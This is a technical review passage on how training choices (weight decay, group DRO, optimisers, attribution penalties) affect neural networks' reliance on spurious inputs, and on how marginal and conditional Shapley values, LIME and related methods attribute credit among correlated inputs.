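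## Experiments that try to change the choice

An engineer whose network has learned a shortcut can collect examples in which the cues disagree, or keep the data and change how the network trains. Studies of the second approach mostly report worst-group accuracy. Researchers group the test examples by label and spurious input, and measure accuracy on the group where the network does worst. One such group is water birds photographed on land. A network that relies on the background does badly on these photos, but a network can also do badly on them because the training data contained few of them, so worst-group accuracy is only indirect evidence that a network relies on the spurious input.

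### Weight decay

DecoyMNIST consists of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training images the shade of the patch always matches the digit, and in the test images it is unrelated. Some training methods use masks to mark the patch as irrelevant and penalise the network for high attribution scores there. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, varied both the strength of weight decay and the share of training images with a mask. For four methods, worst-group accuracy did not depend on the share of images with masks but varied greatly with weight decay, peaking at one setting and falling quickly on either side. The exception was Cert-R4, the strictest of their own methods, which worked equally well at every strength of weight decay and failed only when no images had masks.

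This result applies to DecoyMNIST. On DecoyDERM, which adds coloured patches to images of skin lesions, most methods did slightly worse with fewer masks. Ghitu and colleagues still call weight decay critical there, but they report that the accuracy of two methods hardly changed with either setting, which only weakly supports the claim.

Weight decay also affects how often a network repeats information internally. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained a wide image classifier on CIFAR-10, then tested it using only random subsets of the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, without retraining. With weight decay, 128 neurons were enough to classify every training image correctly, and different subsets carried the same information, differing only by independent noise. Without weight decay, the errors of different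 subsets stayed correlated. The duplication required a training error of zero, and it did not appear on ImageNet, where even the widest network misclassified about 8% of the training images.

A network with duplicate neurons doesn't necessarily use several redundant inputs, because all the copies could encode the same shortcut. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, writes that wide networks learn redundant representations "instead of overfitting to spurious correlation". But the experiments measured error on ordinary test images and did not include a known spurious input.

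### Strong regularisation and group labels

The best-known early study of regularisation and spurious inputs is by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They compared standard training, which minimises the average loss, with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\,\ell(\theta; x, y),$$

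where $\hat P_g$ is the training data in group $g$. This requires a group label for every training example, so somebody has to know the spurious input in advance.

They used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA is a set of face photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious input. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are spuriously associated with contradiction. They raised the L2 penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. They also tried stopping training early.

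| Worst-group test accuracy | Usual penalty | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard training | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard training | 65.7% | no gain | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 66.4% | no gain | 77.7% |

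With the usual penalty, the networks fitted almost every training example, including the 56 water birds on land among 4,795 Waterbirds images. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, group DRO has little to improve. A strong penalty prevents a perfect fit, so the network must make some errors. Standard training made them mostly on the rare group, where training accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% under group DRO.

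Later work found that much of the problem lies in the last layer. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, cites two 2022 papers, by Kirichenko and colleagues and Izmailov and colleagues, in which retraining only the last layer matched or beat more complicated methods. This suggests that standard training often learns the core features but gives them too little weight. But those features don't always reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrained a classifier on features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

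The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects which inputs a model uses. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that high rates reduced reliance on spurious inputs across several datasets, networks and optimisers. It attributes this to confident mistakes on examples where the cues conflict, since these mistakes produce large gradients.

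### Optimisers

*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam on handwritten digits that have a coloured 2 × 2 pixel patch in one corner. When the patch had the wrong colour at test time, a two-layer network was 66.6% accurate if trained with SGD and 86% accurate if trained with Adam. The SGD network's predictions also matched those of a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which suggests that the SGD network learned a simpler rule.

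AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights, can handle a reversed shortcut better or worse than SGD with an L2 penalty, depending on how many of the image's input coordinates carry the shortcut. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) put the same shortcut on either 4 or 196 coordinates, keeping the sum of its squares constant. AdamW did much better than SGD with L2 when the shortcut was on 4 coordinates and much worse when it was on 196. Spreading the shortcut did not change any of the 3,920 test predictions from SGD with L2 over ten random seeds. Rotating the inputs turns one version of the shortcut into the other, and rotation leaves an L2 penalty unchanged.

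AdamW's weight decay acts more like a limit on the size of each individual weight. If no weight in a linear model can exceed $c$, a shortcut of length 1 spread evenly over $k$ coordinates has size $1/\sqrt k$ on each, so it can contribute at most $k \cdot c/\sqrt k = c\sqrt k$ to the output. That is $2c$ on 4 coordinates and $14c$ on 196. A faint tint over the whole image can therefore contribute seven times as much as an equally strong corner patch.

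*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser now popular for training language models. Muon computes the usual update for a weight matrix, decomposes it into independent directions, and gives them all the same size. If the decomposition is $USV^\top$, with the sizes in $S$, Muon applies $UV^\top$.

In one experiment, small convolutional networks were trained with SGD or Muon on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position gave away the digit. They were then tested on digits without the pixel and on digits whose pixel pointed to another digit. With a pixel intensity of 1, the SGD network ended up following the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. SGD also reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. With brighter pixels, the order reversed and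 Muon did better. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

Theory for two-layer linear networks suggests why. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns a feature of strength $s$ in a time proportional to $1/s$, so it learns strong features first. A simplified Muon learns all features at the same speed and finishes each in a time proportional to $\sqrt s$. If two features have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker feature as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes half as long. SGD learns the digit before the shortcut when the pixel is dim, because the digit is then the stronger feature. When the pixel is bright, SGD learns the shortcut first, and it becomes an advantage that Muon learns both at the same speed.

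The comparison has two weaknesses. It uses peak accuracy on digits without the pixel, but an engineer would need such digits to know when training had reached that peak. Dragutinović and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.1 with Muon but mention none for SGD, so the optimiser may not explain the whole difference.

### Penalising attribution on marked regions

In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a more direct approach in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Somebody marks the irrelevant part of each training example with a mask $m$, which is 1 for irrelevant inputs and 0 for the rest. At every training step, the method computes the prediction and its gradient with respect to the inputs, keeps the gradient only where the mask is 1, and adds the squared size of what remains to the loss:

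$$\ell\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \gamma\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication, and $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. The first term rewards the right answer, the second penalises attribution to the marked inputs, and the third is weight decay. The optimiser changes the parameters to lower the sum.

In the linear example with two copies and $\lambda = 0.1$, marking the second copy and setting $\gamma = 1$ changes the weights from 0.476 each to 0.840 and 0.076. The mask specifies which copy the model should ignore, information that is not in the data.

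A low gradient score proves low reliance in a linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere, but not in a neural network. Suppose a hospital tag is coded as 0 or 1 and the network's output is $3x^2 - 2x^3$, where $x$ is the tag. The slope, $6x - 6x^2$, is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty is zero for every training example. Yet changing the tag from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1. Training against the gradient score could encourage such a function, because the network would still benefit from the shortcut while avoiding the penalty.

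Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient that occurs when the marked inputs change by up to $\epsilon$. Their method, R4 (the 2017 method is R3), minimises

$$\ell\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \gamma \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \le \epsilon} \lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi)\rVert.$$

If the slope never exceeds $\delta$ in this range, changing the marked inputs by up to $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. A low score then proves low reliance, but only on the marked inputs and only for changes of up to $\epsilon$.

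Finding the exact maximum takes too long for a large network, so the method has three versions that approximate it. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the one that gives the largest value. Adv-R4 searches step by step for a change that gives a large value, as an attacker would. Both can miss the maximum. Cert-R4 calculates the range of possible values at every layer to get an upper limit, which may be far above the true maximum. As written, the formulas for Rand-R4 and Cert-R4 measure how much the slope changes from its value at the original example, so they would not penalise a constant slope. The support for these two versions therefore comes more from the experiments than from the derivation.

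| Worst-group accuracy | DecoyMNIST | DecoyDERM | Decoy IMDB | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| R3 (2017) | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Decoy IMDB contains film reviews, and the first word of each training review, "spielberg" or "jonah", reveals its label. ISIC contains images of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only beside benign ones, and Plant contains microscope images of leaves. The gains are large, though results on Plant varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs for R3 and Rand-R4. R3 also used weight decay, unlike standard training. Since masks made no difference to R3 on DecoyMNIST once weight decay was held fixed, the attribution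 penalty may explain little of the rise from 22.4% to 85.4%. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on DecoyMNIST and failed without masks, so its result is better evidence that such a penalty can work.

A network can also have low scores on the marked region because it responds weakly to everything. On ISIC, R3 made the gradients very stable in the marked regions, but they were almost equally stable elsewhere. Average accuracy across groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. A useful check therefore compares the marked region with the rest of the image and also measures accuracy.

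Masks that were too large did the most damage, because they also penalised core inputs, while masks that were too small did little harm. Ghitu and colleagues also warn, citing a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues, that suppressing one of several shortcuts can make a network rely more on the others.

### Blocking what the network has already learned

Yunis tries to make networks learn more features without specifying which ones are spurious. The test case is a dataset by Shah and colleagues, in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Shah and colleagues found that every network they tried used only the digit, and that larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not change this.

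The method trains a network to convergence and decomposes each weight matrix into directions ordered by strength. It stores the three strongest input directions of each matrix as the columns of $V$, and then trains a new network from scratch. At every step it removes the stored directions from the gradient,

$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^\top),$$

and from the weights themselves. After each round it adds three more directions to the list.

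In early rounds, swapping the digits while keeping the labels produced an error of nearly 100%, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors above 70%, so the later networks were using the photographs. They made more errors on ordinary validation images because photographs are harder to classify than digits. Using Muon alone did not produce this shift to the photographs, even though Muon gives weaker directions more influence. A linear classifier trained on the networks' middle layers to distinguish cars from trucks reached 65.1% accuracy for early rounds and 69.3% for later ones, a small difference given the variation between runs.

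This method cannot separate two inputs that are exact copies of each other. A network with equal first-layer weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ has learned the direction of their sum. Once the method blocks that direction, the next network can use only $x_1 - x_2$, which is always zero. The method also cannot identify which feature is core, so if the first network has learned the core feature, the next will have to use something else.

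Blocking also failed to scale. Yunis trained groups of networks on small ImageNet images and tested how well a linear classifier could use their combined features on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 30.4% with blocking, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Networks can apparently satisfy the constraint by encoding the same features in different directions. Penalising similarity between the networks' responses to the same images raised accuracy to 35.7%, but did not improve language modelling.

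### Comparison with the theory of regularisation

Bombari and Mondelli's theory of ridge regression predicts that a penalty can improve accuracy on ordinary test data while increasing reliance on a spurious input. The results of standard training on CelebA fit this pattern. The strong L2 penalty raised average test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%. The mechanism may differ, though, because the penalty also stopped the network from memorising rare examples, which could lower worst-group accuracy without changing which cue the network prefers.

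Weight decay seems to have helped on DecoyMNIST and hurt on Waterbirds. This may be because ridge favours a signal that many inputs carry together. A digit covers more pixels than a small patch, while a background usually covers more pixels than a bird, so the same penalty could favour the core input in DecoyMNIST and the spurious input in Waterbirds. Neither study tested this, and they also differ in other ways. For example, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, while the DecoyMNIST networks started from random weights.

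The duplicated neurons are consistent with the calculation for noisy copies, where a linear model reduces its error by averaging several measurements of one signal. The theory of ReLU networks predicts them less clearly, because splitting a neuron into smaller identical ones does not change the weight-decay penalty.

Gradient starvation predicts that a strong feature weakens the network's response to another. The optimiser experiments partly support this, since a brighter pixel reduced SGD's use of the digit. But Dragutinović and colleagues could decode both features from the last hidden layer throughout training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that an easier spurious feature delays learning of the core feature, and finds in experiments that the network keeps the spurious feature after learning the core one. In these cases the network still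 learns the core feature, although the shortcut delays or outweighs it. This would explain why retraining only the last layer can work so well.

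## Theory of attribution on correlated inputs

Penalties, starting weights and optimisers all affect how a model divides its weight between redundant inputs. An analyst who has only the finished model must infer that division from its behaviour, and some attribution methods cannot do this even in the simplest case. In that case, both inputs are copies of a signal $s$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is $y = s$. The models $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ all predict every example perfectly, but they rely on different inputs.

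### Scores for three equivalent models

The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$, in that order. The local methods explain the example $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, integrated gradients uses a baseline of zero, and the global methods use squared error.

| Method | $f = x_1$ | $f = x_2$ | $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
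| Marginal Shapley values | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LOCO | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first three rows agree because the models are linear. The gradient is the weight, and the other two methods multiply the weight by the input's distance from its baseline or mean, which is 1 here. The methods can disagree when the model is non-linear. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the point (5, 1), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while Shapley values attribute 170 and 46.

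Permutation importance replaces $x_1$ with an unrelated draw $\tilde x_1$ of the same variance. For $f = x_1$, the error rises from 0 to $\mathbb{E}(s - \tilde x_1)^2 = 2$. For the average, the shuffled copy supplies only half of the output, so the error is $\mathbb{E}\bigl((s - \tilde x_1)/2\bigr)^2 = 0.5$. In general, if the weights sum to 1, an input with weight $w_j$ scores $2w_j^2$. Ten copies with equal weight would score 0.02 each, for a total of 0.2, although the prediction depends entirely on the signal they carry. A group of correlated inputs with low permutation scores may therefore matter a lot. Shuffling all the copies with the same permutation gives the group a score of 2 in all of these models.

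LOCO gives zero throughout because the refitted model can use the remaining copy, so it cannot show which copy the current model uses.

The methods that do distinguish the models all depend on the models' outputs when the copies differ. This is true even of integrated gradients. Its path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the line $x_1 = x_2$, but the partial derivatives along the path depend on outputs just off that line. For example, adding $c(x_1 - x_2)$ to the model $f = x_1$ changes no prediction on real examples, where $x_1 = x_2$, but it changes the gradient from (1, 0) to $(1 + c, -c)$.

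### Deriving the two kinds of Shapley value

With two inputs, the Shapley formula averages over the two orders in which the inputs can become known:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

and likewise for $\phi_2$. Take the model $f = x_1$, let the inputs be standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, and explain the example $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

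| Known inputs | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal calculation then draws $x_1$ from all examples, where its mean is 0. The conditional calculation draws it from examples with $x_2 = 1$, where its mean is 0.9. The marginal values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0,$$

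and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.9) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.45.$$

So the conditional method gives almost half of the credit to an input that the model ignores. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional values for any linear model with two standardised inputs:

$$\phi_1 = w_1x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(w_2x_1 - w_1x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = w_2x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(w_1x_2 - w_2x_1).$$

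At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the difference between the two scores is $(1 - \rho)(w_1 - w_2)$. This is 10% of the difference between the weights when the correlation is 0.9, and 1% when it is 0.99. Analysts usually have to estimate the conditional averages from data, and a small estimation error could easily hide a difference of that size.

Conditional scores can miss a shortcut. For a core input and a spurious one with a correlation of 0.9, least squares gives the weights (1, 0), while ridge at a strength of 0.1 gives (0.725, 0.225). At this example, the spurious input's marginal score is 0 for least squares and 0.225 for ridge. Its conditional score is 0.45 for both models, so an engineer who looked only at that score would not notice that the ridge model uses the spurious input.

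With exact copies, the remaining difference disappears too, even for non-linear models. The conditional $v(S)$ averages the output over examples that can actually occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) therefore concludes that any two models that agree on the data have identical conditional values. Once one copy is known, learning the other never changes $v(S)$, so the two copies always get equal scores. Conditional values therefore cannot show which copy a model uses, however accurately an analyst computes them.

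### The case for marginal values

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined it with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right definition all along. They distinguish a property of a real object, such as a patient's weight, from the number that somebody enters into the model. The properties may influence each other in complicated ways, but each number affects the output only through $f$. Setting some of the numbers by hand gives

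$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S}),$$

where $do$ marks an intervention as opposed to an observation. The right-hand side is the marginal $v(S)$, and it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

Setting an input breaks its link with the missing inputs but keeps the links among them. Some methods instead draw each missing input separately, which Chen and colleagues call the product of marginals in their 2022 survey. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, the model $f = x_1x_2$ has an average output of 0.5, but drawing the two inputs separately would lower that average to 0.25.

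Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from axioms, which are formal requirements for a method. The Dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the model's output. Conditional values violate it, as the derivation above shows, so an analyst doing a fairness audit might conclude that a model uses a forbidden input when it does not. Sundararajan and Najmi also found this violation in a lasso model fitted to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten inputs, but the conditional values of the other seven were not zero.

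Another of their examples shows that the conditional score can mislead about the direction of an input's effect. The model is $f = 100x + y$, and the pairs $(x, y)$ = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. At (1, 0), the conditional score of $y$ is 16.1. Raising $y$ to 1 raises the output by 1, but the score falls to −7.9. This is because $x$ is always 1 when $y$ is 0, so learning that $y$ is 0 substantially raises the expected output.

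Sundararajan and Najmi recommend comparing an example with one chosen baseline. They obtain marginal values by averaging the attributions over randomly drawn baselines. A chosen baseline can match the example on features that a person cannot change. To explain a refused loan, for instance, an analyst could use a baseline with the applicant's age, so that age gets no credit.

Rozenfeld adds a causal objection to conditional values. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, counting only the order that puts the cause first gives the scores (1, 0). If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, it gives (0.1, 0.9). The conditional values (0.55, 0.45) are the average of the two, so Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. The algebra is right, but the objection applies only if users want a causal score. A user who asks only how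 much an input reveals about the prediction can accept the average without assuming that either input causes the other.

A score can be true to the model and still be hard to interpret. Haufe and colleagues, for instance, list both marginal and conditional SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables.

### Impossible inputs

Marginal values require the model's output for combinations of inputs that may never occur. Rozenfeld, who favours them, gives the example of a model whose inputs are a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Filling in the missing inputs can produce a child who is licensed to drive. This does little harm in a linear model, since its weights are the same everywhere, but a neural network has not been trained on such cases and its output for them could be almost anything.

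Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, object to Kernel SHAP, a common way of approximating Shapley values, because it assumes that inputs are independent. They note that the conditional expectation is the best guess of the model's output, in squared error, for someone who knows only some of the inputs. They extend Kernel SHAP to estimate Shapley values based on this expectation, and report that their estimates are closer to the true Shapley values than those of the original method. However, they define the true values as the conditional ones, so their experiments test how well each method estimates conditional values but don't test whether users should want them.

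Frye and colleagues make the objection about impossible inputs directly. In one experiment, they generated data with 20 inputs, each a noisy reading of the same hidden bit. In 1% of examples, the outliers, the first five inputs followed the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a method for detecting unusual examples, identified all the outliers. A correct explanation should give the five reversed inputs the five largest scores. Marginal values failed this test for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and about two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. The marginal calculation mixes readings from examples with different hidden bits, so it creates new outliers while explaining an existing one.

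This is good evidence against marginal values for a model whose only task is to detect broken correlations, but weaker evidence about models in general. The correct answer in the experiment comes from how the researchers generated the data, and a forest could classify correctly by relying on other inputs as well. Simulations that vary the model and the correlation can test how badly fitted models extrapolate.

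In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex, a protected attribute. The original and fine-tuned networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the conditional scores of the two networks remained similar. Frye and colleagues took this to mean that the marginal score hid a bias the network still had.

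Janzing and colleagues could reply that the score was correct, because the new network no longer used the sex column. Both descriptions are true, but they are relevant to different legal and practical questions. The marginal score shows whether the network responds to an applicant's recorded sex when everything else stays the same. The conditional score shows whether recorded sex is informative about the prediction. It can be informative because the network reconstructs sex from other columns or because the network uses an input that merely differs between men and women, and a high conditional score does not show which.

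Deliberate deception is a more serious problem for marginal values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, in which the attacker builds a model that discriminates on real applicants but not on the unrealistic combinations of inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanation makes the model look fair. Conditional values are immune to this attack because they never use those combinations, at least if the analyst can estimate the conditional distributions accurately.

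Rozenfeld regards poor extrapolation as a practical difficulty that better methods may reduce, but considers conditional values fundamentally flawed because they neglect causality. This view underestimates the difficulty of extrapolation when inputs are copies of each other, because no training example constrains what the model does when they differ. That behaviour matters only if one input can change without the other in practice, as with a joint and a hospital tag.

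### Whether the purpose settles the choice

Chen and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither kind of value is better in general, and they tested each on a task that suits it. For the first task, they trained a logistic regression model to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each borrower's inputs once by each kind of value, then set as many as ten inputs to their averages, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they used the ranking by marginal values.

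That result was nearly guaranteed, because setting an input to its average in a linear model changes the log odds by $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the marginal Shapley value. The experiment confirms that marginal values suit this use, but it provides little independent evidence for them.

For the second task, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by marginal and by conditional values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also credited genes that lasso had left out in favour of correlated ones. When they replaced lasso with an elastic net, the marginal ranking improved, because the elastic net spread weight across correlated genes. A biologist can therefore account for correlated genes either when fitting the model or when explaining it.

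Frye and colleagues give a theoretical reason why conditional values describe the data. If a classifier has learned the true probabilities, the conditional $v(S)$ equals $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the known inputs, which does not depend on the model. They checked this on survey data with ten yes/no inputs about drug use by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the inputs. The average gain in accuracy from adding an input agreed with its conditional score from a single forest.

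Shapley values can be unsuitable even when the goal is to learn about the data. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Shapley importance divides shared information among redundant inputs. If two inputs are perfect copies of a label with variance 1, each receives 0.5, although either copy has a predictive value of 1 alone and adds 0 when the other is already included.

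*MinShap* (2026) explains why the Shapley average is a poor guide for selecting inputs, using a chain in which $x_1$ affects $x_2$, $x_2$ affects $x_3$, and $x_3$ affects the label. If $x_1$ has variance 1 and each later step adds noise of variance 1, the Shapley shares of the explained variance are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ add no information about the label once $x_3$ is known, so someone choosing which inputs to keep should drop both, despite their positive scores.

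Kumar and colleagues doubt that choosing by purpose is enough, because conditional values also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Return to $f = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.9, where the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, and add an exact copy of the unused input $x_2$. The model and its predictions stay the same. But $x_1$ now comes first in only a third of the possible orders, where it gets a credit of 1, and in the rest it follows a copy of $x_2$ and gets 0.1. Its score falls to

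$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 0.1 = 0.4,$$

and the two unused inputs get 0.3 each. Together they outscore the only input that the model uses. Two auditors could thus reach different conclusions about the same model because one of them had listed a redundant column.

Causal knowledge can reduce this dependence. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and others proposed in a separate paper, average only over orders that put causes before their effects. A copy known to be an effect of another input then gets no credit. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) advocates these values for high-dimensional gene data. The scores still depend on the causal assumptions, since $x_1$ in the example above gets either 1 or 0.1 depending on the assumed direction of causation.

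Recent papers disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional values. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, warns that marginal values lead to misleading conclusions when inputs depend strongly on each other. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) acknowledges both positions and mainly uses conditional values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) criticises conditional values using the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of the same yes/no input. But marginal and conditional values both give each copy $x_i - ½$ on every example that can occur, so this model cannot show that one is better than the other.

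The software's default often determines which definition a user gets. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree models, use marginal values by default. TreeSHAP also has an older option that follows the paths of the training data through the trees. Kumar and colleagues class this option as conditional but note that it gives no credit to inputs absent from the trees. Frye and colleagues found that the older option's results roughly followed the marginal ones. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the definition they used along with the scores.

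Marginal values are better than conditional values for finding out which of several correlated inputs a model relies on. As the correlation rises, conditional values lose the difference in how much the model relies on each input, and for exact copies better estimation cannot restore it. Marginal values preserve this difference, but for a flexible model they mix it with the model's behaviour on combinations of input values that may never occur.

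### Restricting the calculation to plausible inputs

A possible compromise is to intervene on the inputs but ignore implausible results. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal Z\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal Z$ is a region of plausible inputs around the data. In effect, the analyst fills in the missing inputs as for marginal values and discards every combination outside $\mathcal Z$. Two of the three researchers had also written the 2019 paper in defence of marginal values.

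The definition requires $\mathcal Z$ to be an open set that contains the example, and the filled-in inputs must have a positive probability of falling inside it. For exact continuous copies, the line $x_1 = x_2$ does not qualify, because it has no width and an independent draw of one copy would almost never match the other. The analyst therefore has to choose a $\mathcal Z$ that allows some difference between the copies.

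The attribution depends on how much the inputs are allowed to differ. For example, we can explain $f = x_1$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, again with a correlation of 0.9, and keep only combinations in which the inputs differ by less than $t$.

| Largest difference allowed | Share of the data inside the region | Score of the unused input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 97% | 0.36 |
| 2 | More than 99.9% | 0.14 |
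| No limit | 100% | 0 |

A narrow region gives a score close to the conditional one, and an unlimited region gives the marginal one. Even when the region contains practically all the data, the unused input $x_2$ still receives credit, because setting it to 1 rules out very low values of $x_1$ and so raises the average of $x_1$. The restriction protects the scores from the model's behaviour far outside the data, including the attack by Slack and colleagues, but it doesn't fully separate the model's use of an input from that input's correlation with another.

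An earlier proposal, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that implausible inputs contribute little. Taufiq and colleagues object that the scores then explain the product instead of the model. Their example has two independent standard Gaussian inputs and the model $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$, so the method gives $x_1$ a score of zero even though it is the only input the model uses.

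### LIME on correlated inputs

LIME trains a second model on perturbed examples, using the outputs of $f$ as labels. If the perturbed inputs are correlated, the second model, like $f$, can fit its labels using different redundant inputs, and its own penalty determines which it uses.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) defines LIME with a ridge penalty. Suppose the perturbations have variance 1 and keep the copies $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal. A ridge penalty of strength 0.1 gives each copy a coefficient of 0.476, whichever copy $f$ uses. A lasso penalty of the same strength, fitted one weight at a time from zero, gives 0.95 to whichever copy comes first in the table. If $x_1$ comes first, LIME with the lasso penalty would attribute the prediction of the model $f = x_2$ to $x_1$, even though $f$ does not depend on $x_1$.

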